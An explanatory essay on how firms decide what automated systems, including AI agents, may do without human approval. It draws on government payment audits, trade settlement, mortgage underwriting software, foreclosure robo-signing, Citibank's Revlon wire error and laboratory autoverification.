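# How firms decide what machines may do without human approval

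## What a firm decides when it sets an approval rule

An approval rule sets which actions a machine may take on its own, which need a person's approval, and which the firm forbids. Every firm that automates a process has such a rule, even if nobody wrote it down. Banks have one for the computers that settle payments, and brokers for their trading programs. Offices need one for robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to operate existing programs through their screens, as a clerk would. More recently, firms have needed approval rules for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools to take actions over several steps.

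### One invoice, four ways

Suppose a supplier bills a firm $2,000, and the firm's software reads the invoice, matches it to an order and prepares the payment. The firm could require a person to approve the payment before it goes out. This resembles maker-checker, a control in which one person enters an action and at least one other must approve it, except that here the maker is software. Or the firm could let the software pay every invoice that matches and send people only the exceptions, meaning the cases the software cannot or may not complete. The matching invoices then go from entry to completion with no manual step, which is called straight-through processing (STP). A more cautious firm might have the software list each payment a few minutes before making it, while a person watches the list and stops anything that looks wrong. A firm could also pay first and audit some or all of the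 invoices later.

*Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes several approval rules that American government offices have used for payments. Traditionally, staff compared the order, the receiving report and the invoice before every payment. In the 1960s agencies began to check only a random sample of small invoices. In the 1980s they made wider use of "fast pay", in which staff examine the invoice after paying it.

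The Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS), which pays military contractors, sent invoices to staff only when its system did not pay them automatically. According to GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003), DFAS handled about 78,000 invoices a month, and the system paid roughly 35,000 of them after built-in checks. The other 43,000 went to about 120 examiners and supervisors, for reasons such as a modified contract or a failed check.

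Whether a firm should pay an invoice before checking it depends a good deal on whether the firm can recover an overpayment. If the supplier will bill again next month, the firm can deduct the overpayment from the next invoice. For this reason, GAO's *Validation After Payment on a Sampling Basis*, a 1997 letter about the US housing department's payments, accepts fast pay for reliable vendors. For new or risky vendors, GAO wanted the department to check before paying.

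### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles and their mechanical arms, and ranked the ways of dividing a job between person and computer in ten levels. Here they are in paraphrase:

| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
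| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it over for execution |
| 2 | The computer lists the options |
| 3 | The computer lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it |
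| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports it only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report it |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

Approval beforehand is level 5, and the watched list of payments is level 6. Audit afterwards is level 7 if the software reports every payment, or level 8 if it reports only when the auditor asks. Handling by exception uses different levels for different invoices. Those that match are handled at level 7 or 8, and those that don't are handled at level 4 or below.

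In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme. They split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action) and gave each function its own level. Two firms that would both say they had automated their payments might set these levels differently. One firm's software might read and match invoices without help but wait at level 5 for a person to approve payment. The other firm might have a clerk type in every invoice and then let the software pay anything under $500.

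If software misreads $1,250 in a document as $12,500, an approver who sees only the extracted figure has nothing to compare it with. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, therefore proposes showing reviewers the image of the source document next to the software's reading.

The levels describe a design but are poor predictors of how people will behave in it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in simulators, agree with the criticism that such models may not match what operators do in complex systems. The levels also leave the choice of level to the firm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which has its own five-level scale, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a firm can make a very capable agent ask before each step.

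### When review pays

Whether the firm should have a person check the invoice at all is partly arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the machine's payment is wrong, L the loss from a wrong payment and c the cost of one review. Let k be the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that a human reviewer detects. Without review, the firm expects to lose pL on each invoice. With review it pays c and still loses p(1 − k)L, because some errors get past the reviewer. Review is the cheaper course when c + p(1 − k)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

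p × k × L > c

Suppose 0.5% of invoices contain an error, each error loses the firm $2,000, and a review costs $4. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $6 per invoice, which is more than the review costs. At a catch rate of 30%, the saving is only $3, which is less than the review costs. The break-even catch rate is 40%. The same calculation gives the money thresholds found in many approval rules. With a 60% catch rate, review is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $1,333.

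Calculations of this kind have long shaped official rules. *Audits by agencies*, a section of US law, lets the head of an agency check only a sample of payment vouchers after deciding that this will save money. In 1975 GAO told each agency to set its own dollar limit for sampling, up to $300, and to justify it with a cost-benefit analysis. By 2000 the ceiling had risen to $2,500.

GAO's formula compares the cost of examining every invoice with the cost of examining a sample plus the projected losses on the rest. If N is the number of invoices and n the size of the sample, sampling is cheaper when nc + (N − n)pL is less than Nc. The sample size cancels out, leaving c > pL. The formula omits the reviewer's catch rate. In the worked example, a firm using it would examine every invoice, since the $4 cost of review is less than the $10 expected loss. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors,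 each review prevents $3 of expected loss, and the firm wastes a dollar per invoice.

The standard cost-loss model, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) presents it, also omits the errors that remain after review. It recommends review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. Lonkar adds a term for the remaining errors. That term can also cover mistakes the reviewer introduces, which a catch rate does not measure.

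How much reviewers' accuracy matters in practice is hard to measure, but a simulation gives some idea. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models checks on SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, in which software flags suspect cases and people correct them. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors they were shown, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only AI-flagged cases, compared with 21 when reviewers corrected them all. Raising the software's detection rate from 60% to 100% also added four jurisdictions. A failed correction still takes the reviewer's time, so a low correction rate doesn't make review cheaper.

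Firms can choose how thorough a review to require. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups and caught every planted defect, so it saved time compared with no review when more than 4.5% of drafts were defective (27 minutes divided by 600). A single lookup caught 32% of defects, enough to save time at defect rates above about 1.6%. These catch rates come from 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, and human reviewers may well behave differently.

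The cost of a review may also differ from $4. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats reviewers' time as a queue, in which extra minutes on one draft delay all the other work. A review then costs the reviewer's wage plus the cost of the delay, and the total rises as the team gets busier.

A single error rate for all invoices is a simplification too. A firm would rather review only the doubtful ones, but it needs some signal of which ones are doubtful. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much of an AI tool's output a person had to check in six kinds of document work from financial services. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, the person had to check 100% of the output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. The instructions a firm gives its tool therefore partly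 determine how much approval work remains.

### Exposure before a stop

The cost rule treats each invoice error as a separate accident, but software can also fail in a way that makes every payment wrong. Suppose a system pays ten $2,000 invoices a minute, and an update sends all the payments to the wrong account. The firm loses $20,000 a minute, or $600,000 if someone halts the system after half an hour. This second quantity, the exposure before a stop, is the loss per minute multiplied by the minutes until someone halts the system. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012 after a faulty software update.

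An average cost doesn't show this. Removing the reviewer with the 30% catch rate saves the firm a dollar per invoice. If the half-hour failure happens once in a million invoices, it adds 60 cents to the average cost of each, so removing the reviewer still saves money on average. But the firm has to come up with the $600,000 in one afternoon. It also has no good way of knowing that the frequency is one in a million, since it has probably never seen the event.

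Prior approval limits losses by slowing payments down, an effect that the catch rate doesn't measure. If a clerk approves one $2,000 payment a minute, the firm can lose no more than $2,000 a minute, even if the clerk notices nothing. A clerk with a 30% chance of spotting each bad payment would probably notice one within the first few, although an error that looks right once may look right every time. A firm that removes prior approval loses the limit on speed as well as the check, and should set another limit.

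One option is a hard block, a limit that the user cannot override, such as a cap on total payments per minute. A soft block is a warning that stops an action until the user overrides it. A kill switch halts the automated system and cancels its pending actions, which shortens the time during which money is lost but doesn't reduce the loss per minute. It cannot recover money already sent, and someone has to notice the problem before using it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reviews research that found that people who supervise highly automated systems tend to be worse at taking over when the system fails.

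*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for expected harm: the probability of failure × the value at risk × the machine's authority × the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. The book offers the formula as a way of thinking and does not support it with measurements. It still shows that a firm can reduce expected harm without making the machine more accurate, by narrowing what the machine may do and adding points where a person can see what it is doing.

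### The written rule and what people do

A clear written federal policy required DFAS to examine every voucher above $2,500 in full before paying it. About 55,000 vouchers a month were above that amount. GAO found that the independent review team examined about 1,500 of them, less than 3%, though other staff had seen many of the rest while preparing them by hand. DFAS asked to sample vouchers up to $500,000 instead of examining each one. GAO refused, remarking that DFAS seemed to be basing the threshold on the number of available staff when it should have based it on an acceptable level of risk.

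No one at DFAS was necessarily careless. Certifying officers were personally liable for the payments they authorised, but they relied on the system and signed because the volume made it "virtually impossible" to review every invoice, as GAO had already written in 2000.

At the extreme, sign-off becomes nominal, meaning that a person approves without enough time, information or power to change the outcome. The reviewer then catches almost no errors, but the firm still pays for the review. Practice can also differ from policy in the opposite direction. If staff override most of the machine's recommendations, replacing them with other decisions, the machine decides much less than the policy suggests. Many AI agents have an auto-approve setting that lets them act without asking permission for each action. A user can switch it on in seconds, even while the firm's policy still requires approval.

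Firms have a financial reason to check less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling while the cost of verifying the result rises, because experts are scarce and errors can take a long time to appear. It predicts that firms will deploy the machines anyway and let hidden risks build up. The model is theoretical, but the DFAS figures show that a shortage of examiners can reduce checking even where the law requires them to examine everything.

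### Reversals, incidents and the evidence for them

An incident is an event in which a machine's action, or the failure to stop one, causes loss or harm. A reversal is a firm's decision to restore human work or approval that it had removed. Either can happen without the other. A firm whose software pays a batch of invoices twice may keep the software and add a hard block. Another firm may bring its clerks back even though its software never made a serious mistake.

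A firm may restore human approval for several reasons. It may have found too many errors, or found that handling the exceptions cost more than the old process. A new law may require a person's approval, or angry customers may have made the automation too embarrassing to keep. Only a reversal over errors is direct evidence that the machine had too much freedom for its accuracy. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these causes apart, and firms have reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

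Surviving records overrepresent failures. When a regulator investigates a failure, it can compel a firm to hand over documents, and the enforcement file may describe the failure minute by minute. A firm whose software pays invoices correctly for ten years produces no such file. If 1,000 firms dropped prior approval and ten suffered a large loss, 99% would have avoided one. But someone who read only the ten files would find approval missing in every case and could easily conclude that dropping it is reckless. Judging the rule also requires data on the other 990 firms and the loss rate among firms that kept approval, most of which doesn't exist.

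An error-free record is weaker evidence than it seems. By the formula Lonkar gives, a firm must check 598 invoices without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, and about 2,995 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but errors on invoices that share a supplier's template are likely to occur together.

Surveys cover firms that never appear in enforcement files, but they mostly record what managers intend or believe. Ahuja notes that the often-quoted stall rates for company AI projects are survey findings, not controlled measurements. A manager who answers that a person approves every payment is describing the written rule, and DFAS could have given the same answer.

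## Straight-through processing in payments, securities and mortgages since the 1970s

In the late 1960s American brokers still delivered paper share certificates by hand. Trading grew so fast that in 1968 the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays to let the back offices catch up. In 1973 the industry set up the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds the certificates in one place and records changes of ownership as account entries. In 1977 the SWIFT network began to replace the telexes banks used for payment instructions with messages in fixed formats. Once a trade or a payment consisted of standard fields, a computer could check it and pass it on, and firms had to decide which ones a clerk still needed to see.

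### From order to settlement

Suppose a pension fund's investment manager buys 10,000 shares at $50 through a broker. The manager tells the broker which client accounts the shares are for. The broker sends back a confirmation listing the security, quantity, price, commission, account and settlement date. The manager, or the custodian bank that holds the fund's assets, compares the confirmation with its own records and affirms the trade if they match. On the settlement date the depository moves the shares to the buyer's account and the money to the seller's.

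If both sides send their details to a central matching service, software can compare them and affirm the trade without anyone looking at it. But if the broker has charged two cents a share and the manager's records show one, the broker expects $500,200, the manager expects to pay $500,100, and the trade becomes an exception. Someone has to look up the agreed commission, call the other firm and get one of the records corrected. A wrong account number stops the trade in the same way, even if the two firms agree about the money. If nobody resolves the difference in time, the trade may fail, meaning the seller doesn't deliver the shares on the settlement date.

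### Limits, tolerances and the repair queue

Most firms set a tolerance for small differences in amount, and the software accepts any difference below it. If a review costs $4, reviewing a difference of $1 isn't worthwhile, but a supplier who learns that the tolerance is $1 can overcharge by 99 cents on every invoice. A careful firm adds up the small differences for each supplier and looks into the total. Some fields, such as account numbers, get no tolerance because one wrong digit would identify someone else's account.

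A value limit determines how many approvals a payment needs based on its size. A bank might let its software release payments up to $50,000, but require one approval above that and two above $10 million. Staff can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a large one, so the bank also needs a cap on the daily total.

Payments that fail a check wait in a repair queue, where a clerk supplies a missing bank code, corrects a name or sends the payment back. Because the clerk can introduce a new error, many banks require a second person to approve repaired payments, a control known as maker-checker, even when they let untouched payments through without approval.

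The usual measure of straight-through processing is the STP rate, the share of transactions that need no manual step. At DFAS, the American military's payment office, the rate was about 45%, which left each examiner or supervisor with about 17 exceptions every working day.

Small changes in a high STP rate matter more than they appear to. Raising the rate from 90% to 95% halves the repair queue. If an automatic payment costs 10 cents and an exception costs another $20, the average cost per payment falls from $2.10 to $1.10, and exceptions account for nearly all of the cost at either rate. Managers therefore have a strong reason to raise the rate. They can do so by cleaning up their data, which prevents exceptions, or by widening the tolerances, which only stops people from seeing them.

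### One day to settle

American share trades settled five business days after the trade until 1995, three days after it until 2017, and two days after it until May 2024. In February 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that cut the time to one day, known as T+1, from 28 May 2024. The *T+1 After Action Report* from DTCC, the company that owns the depository, lists the processes that the industry had to rework, including confirming and affirming trades, recalling lent shares and buying foreign currency.

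The new cutoff for affirming a trade was 9 p.m. New York time on the day of the trade, five hours after the market closes. Staff previously had until late the next morning. The new cutoff is 2 a.m. in London, so a manager there must either prevent mismatches or have a night shift fix those that a clerk would once have fixed in the morning.

Firms affirmed 73% of trades by the 9 p.m. cutoff in January 2024, 83.5% in April and 94.55% on 29 May, the first day of one-day settlement, according to DTCC (2024). The rate rose from 92% to 97.5% for trades that a central service matched and affirmed automatically, and from 51% to 84% for trades that the manager or its custodian had to affirm. The higher rates for automatic matching may partly reflect simpler trades at the firms that use it.

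The shorter deadline did not cause the rise in failed trades that many firms expected. Reuters' *Failed Wall Street trades rate roughly stable under faster settlement* (2024) cites a forecast by the research firm ValueExchange that failed trades would rise from 2.9% to 4.1%. The actual rate on 29 May was 1.90%, compared with 1.92% on the last Friday under the old rules. The forecast started from a rate well above the official one, so the two may count different things. Firms had also prepared for that day for over a year and had extra staff on hand, so a busy day in a later year would be a harder test.

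The European Union, Britain and Switzerland plan to move to one-day settlement on 11 October 2027. Europe has around thirty securities depositories and many currencies, so a mismatch there can involve more firms, which will have just as little time to fix it.

### Automated mortgage underwriting

Firms can check the price and account number on a share trade when they process it, but a lender learns whether it was right to approve a mortgage only years later, when the borrower repays or defaults. In the early 1990s human underwriters still decided nearly all American mortgage applications. They applied cutoffs, such as a maximum loan relative to the value of the house, and used their own judgment for cases near a cutoff.

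Lenders wanted to automate this work because they kept running out of underwriters. When interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993, homeowners rushed to refinance, and approved loans took two months on average to close. Some lenders tried to write their underwriters' reasoning into software. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019) recount in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that the programmers found underwriters had no step-by-step method to copy. A large down payment might make up for a weak income, but underwriters judged from experience how large it had to be. That experience was not necessarily a good guide, because defaults are rare and one underwriter would see too few of them to learn how the risks trade off.

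Freddie Mac, one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, piloted Loan Prospector, a system based on statistics from past loans, in 1994 and released it in 1995. Fannie Mae, the other company, released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time, but early versions mostly automated the company's existing manual guidelines.

Freddie Mac let its Loan Prospector software approve loans but left doubtful cases to people. For most ordinary loans, the software returned either "accept" or "caution". For loans under two government programmes, it returned "refer" instead of "caution". A loan marked "caution" or "refer" could still qualify, but only after a person had underwritten it. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) report in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* that some lenders ran every application through an automated underwriting system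 and sent their underwriters whatever it did not accept.

Lenders were slow to adopt the technology. In the first half of 1997 they put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. An approval by Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. One lender told a trade journal that it loved the system but that it was "still not cost-effective". Another refinancing boom in 1998 made the systems better value, because the alternative was to hire underwriters in a hurry, and by 2001 usage was just over 60%. By 2003 Fannie Mae estimated the saving at up to $1,500 a loan.

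#### Was the software more accurate?

Freddie Mac staff published the best-known comparison of human and automated underwriting, *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003). It used nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought under an affordable-housing scheme. Human underwriters had already classed each loan as accept or caution. The researchers ran the same loans through a reconstruction of the 1995 software and checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by mid-2001. The table shows delinquency rates relative to the average for the whole sample, which is set to 1.

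| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | Human underwriter | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

Where the software and the underwriters disagreed, the software was right far more often. Weighted by group size, the loans that the underwriters accepted had a relative delinquency rate of 1.03, and the loans they marked "caution" had a rate of 0.96, so in this sample their classification was no better than chance.

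That is probably unfair to the underwriters, because the sample includes only loans that lenders made and leaves out the applications that underwriters turned down. The cautioned loans in the sample are those that someone approved anyway, perhaps for good reasons that the word "caution" does not record. The software had no part in choosing the sample, so its results were not affected in this way. Later field experiments on lenders' discretion avoid the problem by assigning cases at random. Still, the software's lead is large, and a person who could reliably tell good loans from bad ones should have shown some sign of it among 1,000 loans.

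Freddie Mac then used the greater accuracy to accept more loans. Gates and colleagues ran the same applications from 2002 through the 1995 and 2002 versions of the software. The 1995 version accepted about 52% of those from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83%. The rest were left for human underwriting or excluded outright.

#### The effect on lending

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the new rules introduced with automated mortgage underwriting mattered more than the faster processing. They compared the lenders that first adopted Loan Prospector with those that first adopted Desktop Underwriter, before and after 1994. Both groups automated at the same time, but only the first group got new statistical rules, so the comparison largely removes the effect of automation itself. The lenders' choice seems to have depended mainly on which of the two companies behind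 these systems they already sold loans to. Among borrowers in the same postal area and income group, the Loan Prospector lenders made about 10% more loans that were large relative to income.

A borrower's debt payments relative to income turned out to predict default poorly. Manual guidelines usually capped those payments at 36% of income. Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, accepted some borrowers at up to 72%, at first mainly those with strong credit or large savings. By 1999 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae were both allowing high ratios much more widely.

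The extra borrowing raised house prices. Prices rose a further 1.8% over three years in postal areas where early Loan Prospector lenders had one standard deviation more business. The time from application to closing fell by only about four days on average. Denials sped up the most, which may mean that some lenders treated a caution as close to a refusal.

Economists disagree about how much automated underwriting contributed to the later housing boom. Foote and colleagues agree that the new systems loosened income limits in the 1990s. But they attribute the boom of the 2000s to a widespread belief that prices would keep rising, because average mortgages grew at all income levels during that boom. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan respond that Loan Prospector also expanded credit across income levels, and that lenders adopted the software gradually, in step with national price growth. Their comparison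 between areas is good evidence that the software raised prices in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about the boom's peak years, because their lending data end in 1996, long before the peak.

They also found that house prices in different counties moved more closely together when lenders there used the same system. When Freddie Mac changed its model, every lender that used it changed its standards at once, whereas thousands of underwriters using their own judgment make different mistakes.

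### The foreclosure affidavits

Some of those mortgages later defaulted, and the lenders' foreclosure paperwork required a person's approval. In about half of American states, a lender has to go to court to take a house. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the loan and the amount owed. After 2007, foreclosures rose far beyond the number that mortgage servicers, the firms that collect payments and handle defaults, had the staff to check.

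Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute during working hours. The affidavits reached him complete, with the borrower's name and the sums already filled in. He said he glanced at the name and figures and signed, without reading the rest or examining the attached records. A notary, who was supposed to witness the signature, stamped the document later. Staff at other servicers worked much the same way, and the press called them robo-signers.

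This sign-off was purely nominal, although the courts believed each case was being checked. Refusing to sign would only have delayed the next document, and adding more signers who worked at the same speed would have made no difference.

Homeowners' lawyers exposed the practice by questioning the signers under oath. In the autumn of 2010, GMAC Mortgage, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America suspended foreclosures in many states while they redid the paperwork. In 2012 the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over the affidavits and other abuses. The settlement required signers to review the evidence personally. Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, and the servicers argued that the sums were mostly correct. But the servicers had to restore the signers' review whatever the error rate, because a false oath is unlawful even when the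 figures are right.

### Three approvals at Citibank

The staff who approved Citibank's payment to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, had more time and only one transaction to consider. Citibank handled the payments on a large loan to Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

The trial court found that Revlon was rearranging part of the loan, and that the simplest way to get Citibank's software to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to direct it to an internal account by filling in three separate fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal".

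A contractor in India entered the payment. He put the internal account in only one of the three fields, "principal", believing that this was enough. A second contractor reviewed the entry and saw the internal account next to the word "principal", as he expected. A Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval, also believing that one field was enough. The bank's instructions required all three fields, but none of the three people noticed the problem.

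The software then warned that funds would leave the bank, without stating the amount, and asked whether to continue. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so a correct payment would have triggered the same warning, and the employee had good reason to click yes. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning. Pop-up warnings also failed to stop Citigroup's $1.4 billion trading error in London in 2022.

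The protection from having two reviewers after the maker depends on how independent their mistakes are. If each catches 60% of errors independently of the other, only 16% of errors get past both. At Citibank all three people misunderstood the same field in the same way, so the second and third approvals added almost nothing. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. A screen showing "total leaving the bank: $900 million" beside the expected $7.8 million would have given them something else to check, and a hard block on payments far above the expected amount would have stopped the payment even if nobody read the screen.

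Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 the trial court allowed them to. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. According to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), reprinted by Citibank's lawyers, the judges called the earlier result a "huge windfall". The loan was not yet due, and such an unusual payment should have made the lenders suspicious. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, more than two years after the transfer, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

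### How laboratories test their limits

Clinical laboratories decide thousands of times a day whether a person must look at a test result before it goes to the doctor. Many let software release results that pass a set of rules, a practice they call autoverification. They put more effort than the banks into testing the rules before relying on them and, unlike the banks, publish what they find.

*Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules that software at a Turkish university hospital uses to decide which test results to release automatically. The software holds a result if it lies outside set limits or differs too much from the patient's previous result. It also holds implausible combinations of results, such as salt levels that suggest the sample came from an arm with a drip in it. Other rules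 check the equipment. If the analyser has failed a quality-control check, or has no quality-control result from the past 24 hours, the software stops releasing results for all patients. It also averages the last 20 patients' results and sends staff a text message if the average drifts. A faulty analyser could produce hundreds of wrong results that each look plausible, and the equipment rules limit how many are released before the problem is caught.

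The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* tell laboratories to check every rule before the software releases anything to a patient. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe how a Beijing hospital did this in stages. Staff first tested the software on 503 invented cases, and it correctly held all 307 that should have gone to a person. They then ran it on real samples for five days. Senior technologists examined 151 of the 4,540 samples it passed and would have held none of them. Over the next three months of routine use, the software released 75.2% of 57,488 samples.

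Even with no errors in a sample of 151, the error rate could still be about 2%. Over the three months of use, the staff also found that some of their limits were too strict, and that technologists were spending time on normal results. They loosened those limits, the release rate rose to 77.8%, and the median time to a result fell from 122 minutes to 89. Results outside the limits still accounted for 70% of what the software held. They were also the most common reason for manual review at another laboratory, described in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*.

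#### What wider limits cost

Loosening a limit saves work but lets more questionable results through. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured both effects in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*. Experts at a Shanghai hospital had originally used their judgment to set tight limits. The researchers replaced these with limits based on the hospital's past results, so that a typical rule would stop only the most extreme 5%, and added some checks. A panel from 20 Chinese laboratories then judged 20,996 reports by hand, and the researchers compared its decisions with those of the old and new rules.

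| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports released automatically | 49.5% | 73.9% |
| Reports held for a person | 10,602 | 5,485 |
| Released reports that the panel would have held | 203 | 442 |
| Share of released reports that the panel would have held | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The new rules saved 5,117 reviews and let through another 239 reports that the panel would have stopped, or about 21 reviews saved for each extra miss. Under the cost rule, the change was worthwhile if a miss does less harm than 21 reviews cost. That depends on the test, since a wrong potassium result, which can signal a dangerous heart rhythm, can do more harm than a slightly wrong cholesterol result. The share of reports that got through, out of all those the panel would have held, more than doubled from 11% to 24%, although the error rate among released reports rose by less than one percentage point.

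These misses are cases where the software disagreed with an expert, but experts also disagree with one another. Ünlü Gül and colleagues gave seven reviewers the same 255 reports that their software had released. One reviewer would have held 6 of them and another 45. A laboratory that compared its software with only one of these two reviewers would have judged it excellent or in need of more work, depending on which one it chose.

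Release rates are also hard to compare, because some laboratories count single tests and others count whole samples. In the laboratory described in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, software released 71.1% of tests but only 21% of tubes, since one held test holds up the whole tube. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports that in July 2017 each of four blood-clotting tests passed about 93% of the time, but all four passed in only 78% of samples. If failures were independent, that figure would have been 75%, but they tend to fall on the same samples. A bank that reported the STP rate of each automated check separately would likewise overstate the share of payments that go through without human approval.

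#### Autonomy that the software has to earn

*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Kingmed, a Chinese laboratory group, built the testing into daily work. At first the software only marks a report green or red, and a person still issues it. Each time the person issues a green report unchanged, the counter for each test on it goes up by one. When the counter for every test on a report passes a target, such as 3,000 or 5,000, the software may release such reports without human approval. If a reviewer changes a green result because a rule was wrong or missing, the counter goes back to zero and automatic release stops. Staff cannot edit an existing rule, so they have to delete it and test the new one from the beginning.

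Of 833 new rules, 51 (about 6%) failed the first round of tests. Most failed because of human errors, such as a misplaced capital letter, that kept the rule from ever firing. Such a rule is hard to notice in use because the only symptom is that no warnings appear.

A tired reviewer who issues green reports without reading them raises the counter just as fast as a careful one, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers are prone to inertia. Once release becomes automatic, fewer people look at the reports, so there are fewer chances to reset the counter. China's national standard partly addresses this by calling for laboratories to repeat the test every year, on at least 5,000 reports or for ten working days. The minimum for the initial test is three months or 50,000 reports. Kingmed released more than 3.5 million reports automatically from 2019 without a clinical complaint, although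 a doctor who receives a slightly wrong result will often have no way to know it.

### Which financial firms suffered losses

Banks do not usually publish figures like these, so outsiders learn about their controls mostly from losses. In *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions*, Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011) studied publicly reported operational losses from 1980 to 2005. These are losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, rather than from bad loans or falling markets. They traced most of the losses to a breakdown of internal control. The firms that suffered them tended to be younger and more complex, with higher credit risk and more protection against takeovers. Their chief executives tended to hold more stock options and receive larger bonuses relative to salary.

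*The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions* (2009), an earlier presentation of the work, covers 925 losses at 176 firms. Chernobai and colleagues compared these with the monthly records of all financial firms in their data, including those with no losses, which cannot be done from enforcement files alone. Larger firms had losses more often, perhaps because they handle more transactions or because the press watches them more closely. The economists suggest that young firms have not yet built up their controls, and that controls work less well in firms with many lines of business. Firms in financial difficulty may also spend less on oversight.

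The data come from court orders, regulators' filings and the press, so small losses that a firm could absorb quietly are underrepresented. Most of the events were fraud or improper business practices. System failures and processing errors, the categories that would include a payment like Citibank's, were a minority. The study also did not measure how much each firm had automated or which actions needed approval, so it cannot show whether firms with more straight-through processing lost more money or less. It does show that controls were more likely to fail at young, complex firms that were short of money.

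## High-speed trading and the loss at Knight Capital, 2005 to 2013

The three people who approved Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders had time to read the screen, and people who handled share trades once had time to check orders too. Until the early 2000s, customers telephoned most orders to a broker, a clerk wrote each one down, and someone else carried it out. According to *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the people who handled an order knew current market prices and could question anything that looked like a clerical error.

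In algorithmic trading, a program decides what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and sends the order itself. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) cites an estimate that such programs accounted for 30% of American share trading in 2005 and about 70% in 2009. The fastest programs could send thousands of messages a second to an exchange, so only another program could check those messages in time.

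### The path of an order

Suppose a trading firm's program places an order to buy 300 shares at $20. The order starts on the firm's server and ends at the exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. Between them is a broker, which has to pay for its customer's trades if the customer can't. After the trade, a clearing house settles it with the brokers on both sides.

Customers' orders traditionally passed through their broker's computers. By the late 2000s, many brokers also offered sponsored access, in which a customer's orders went straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code. The broker remained responsible for them. If nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, traders called the arrangement naked access.

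| Who | Possible checks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Limits on order size, positions and losses | Each check slows the firm's own orders |
| Broker | Limits on order size, positions and credit | It can't see trades made through other brokers |
| Exchange | Limits on order size, price and number of messages | It can't see positions on other exchanges |
| Clearing house | Monitoring of total exposure | The trade has already happened |

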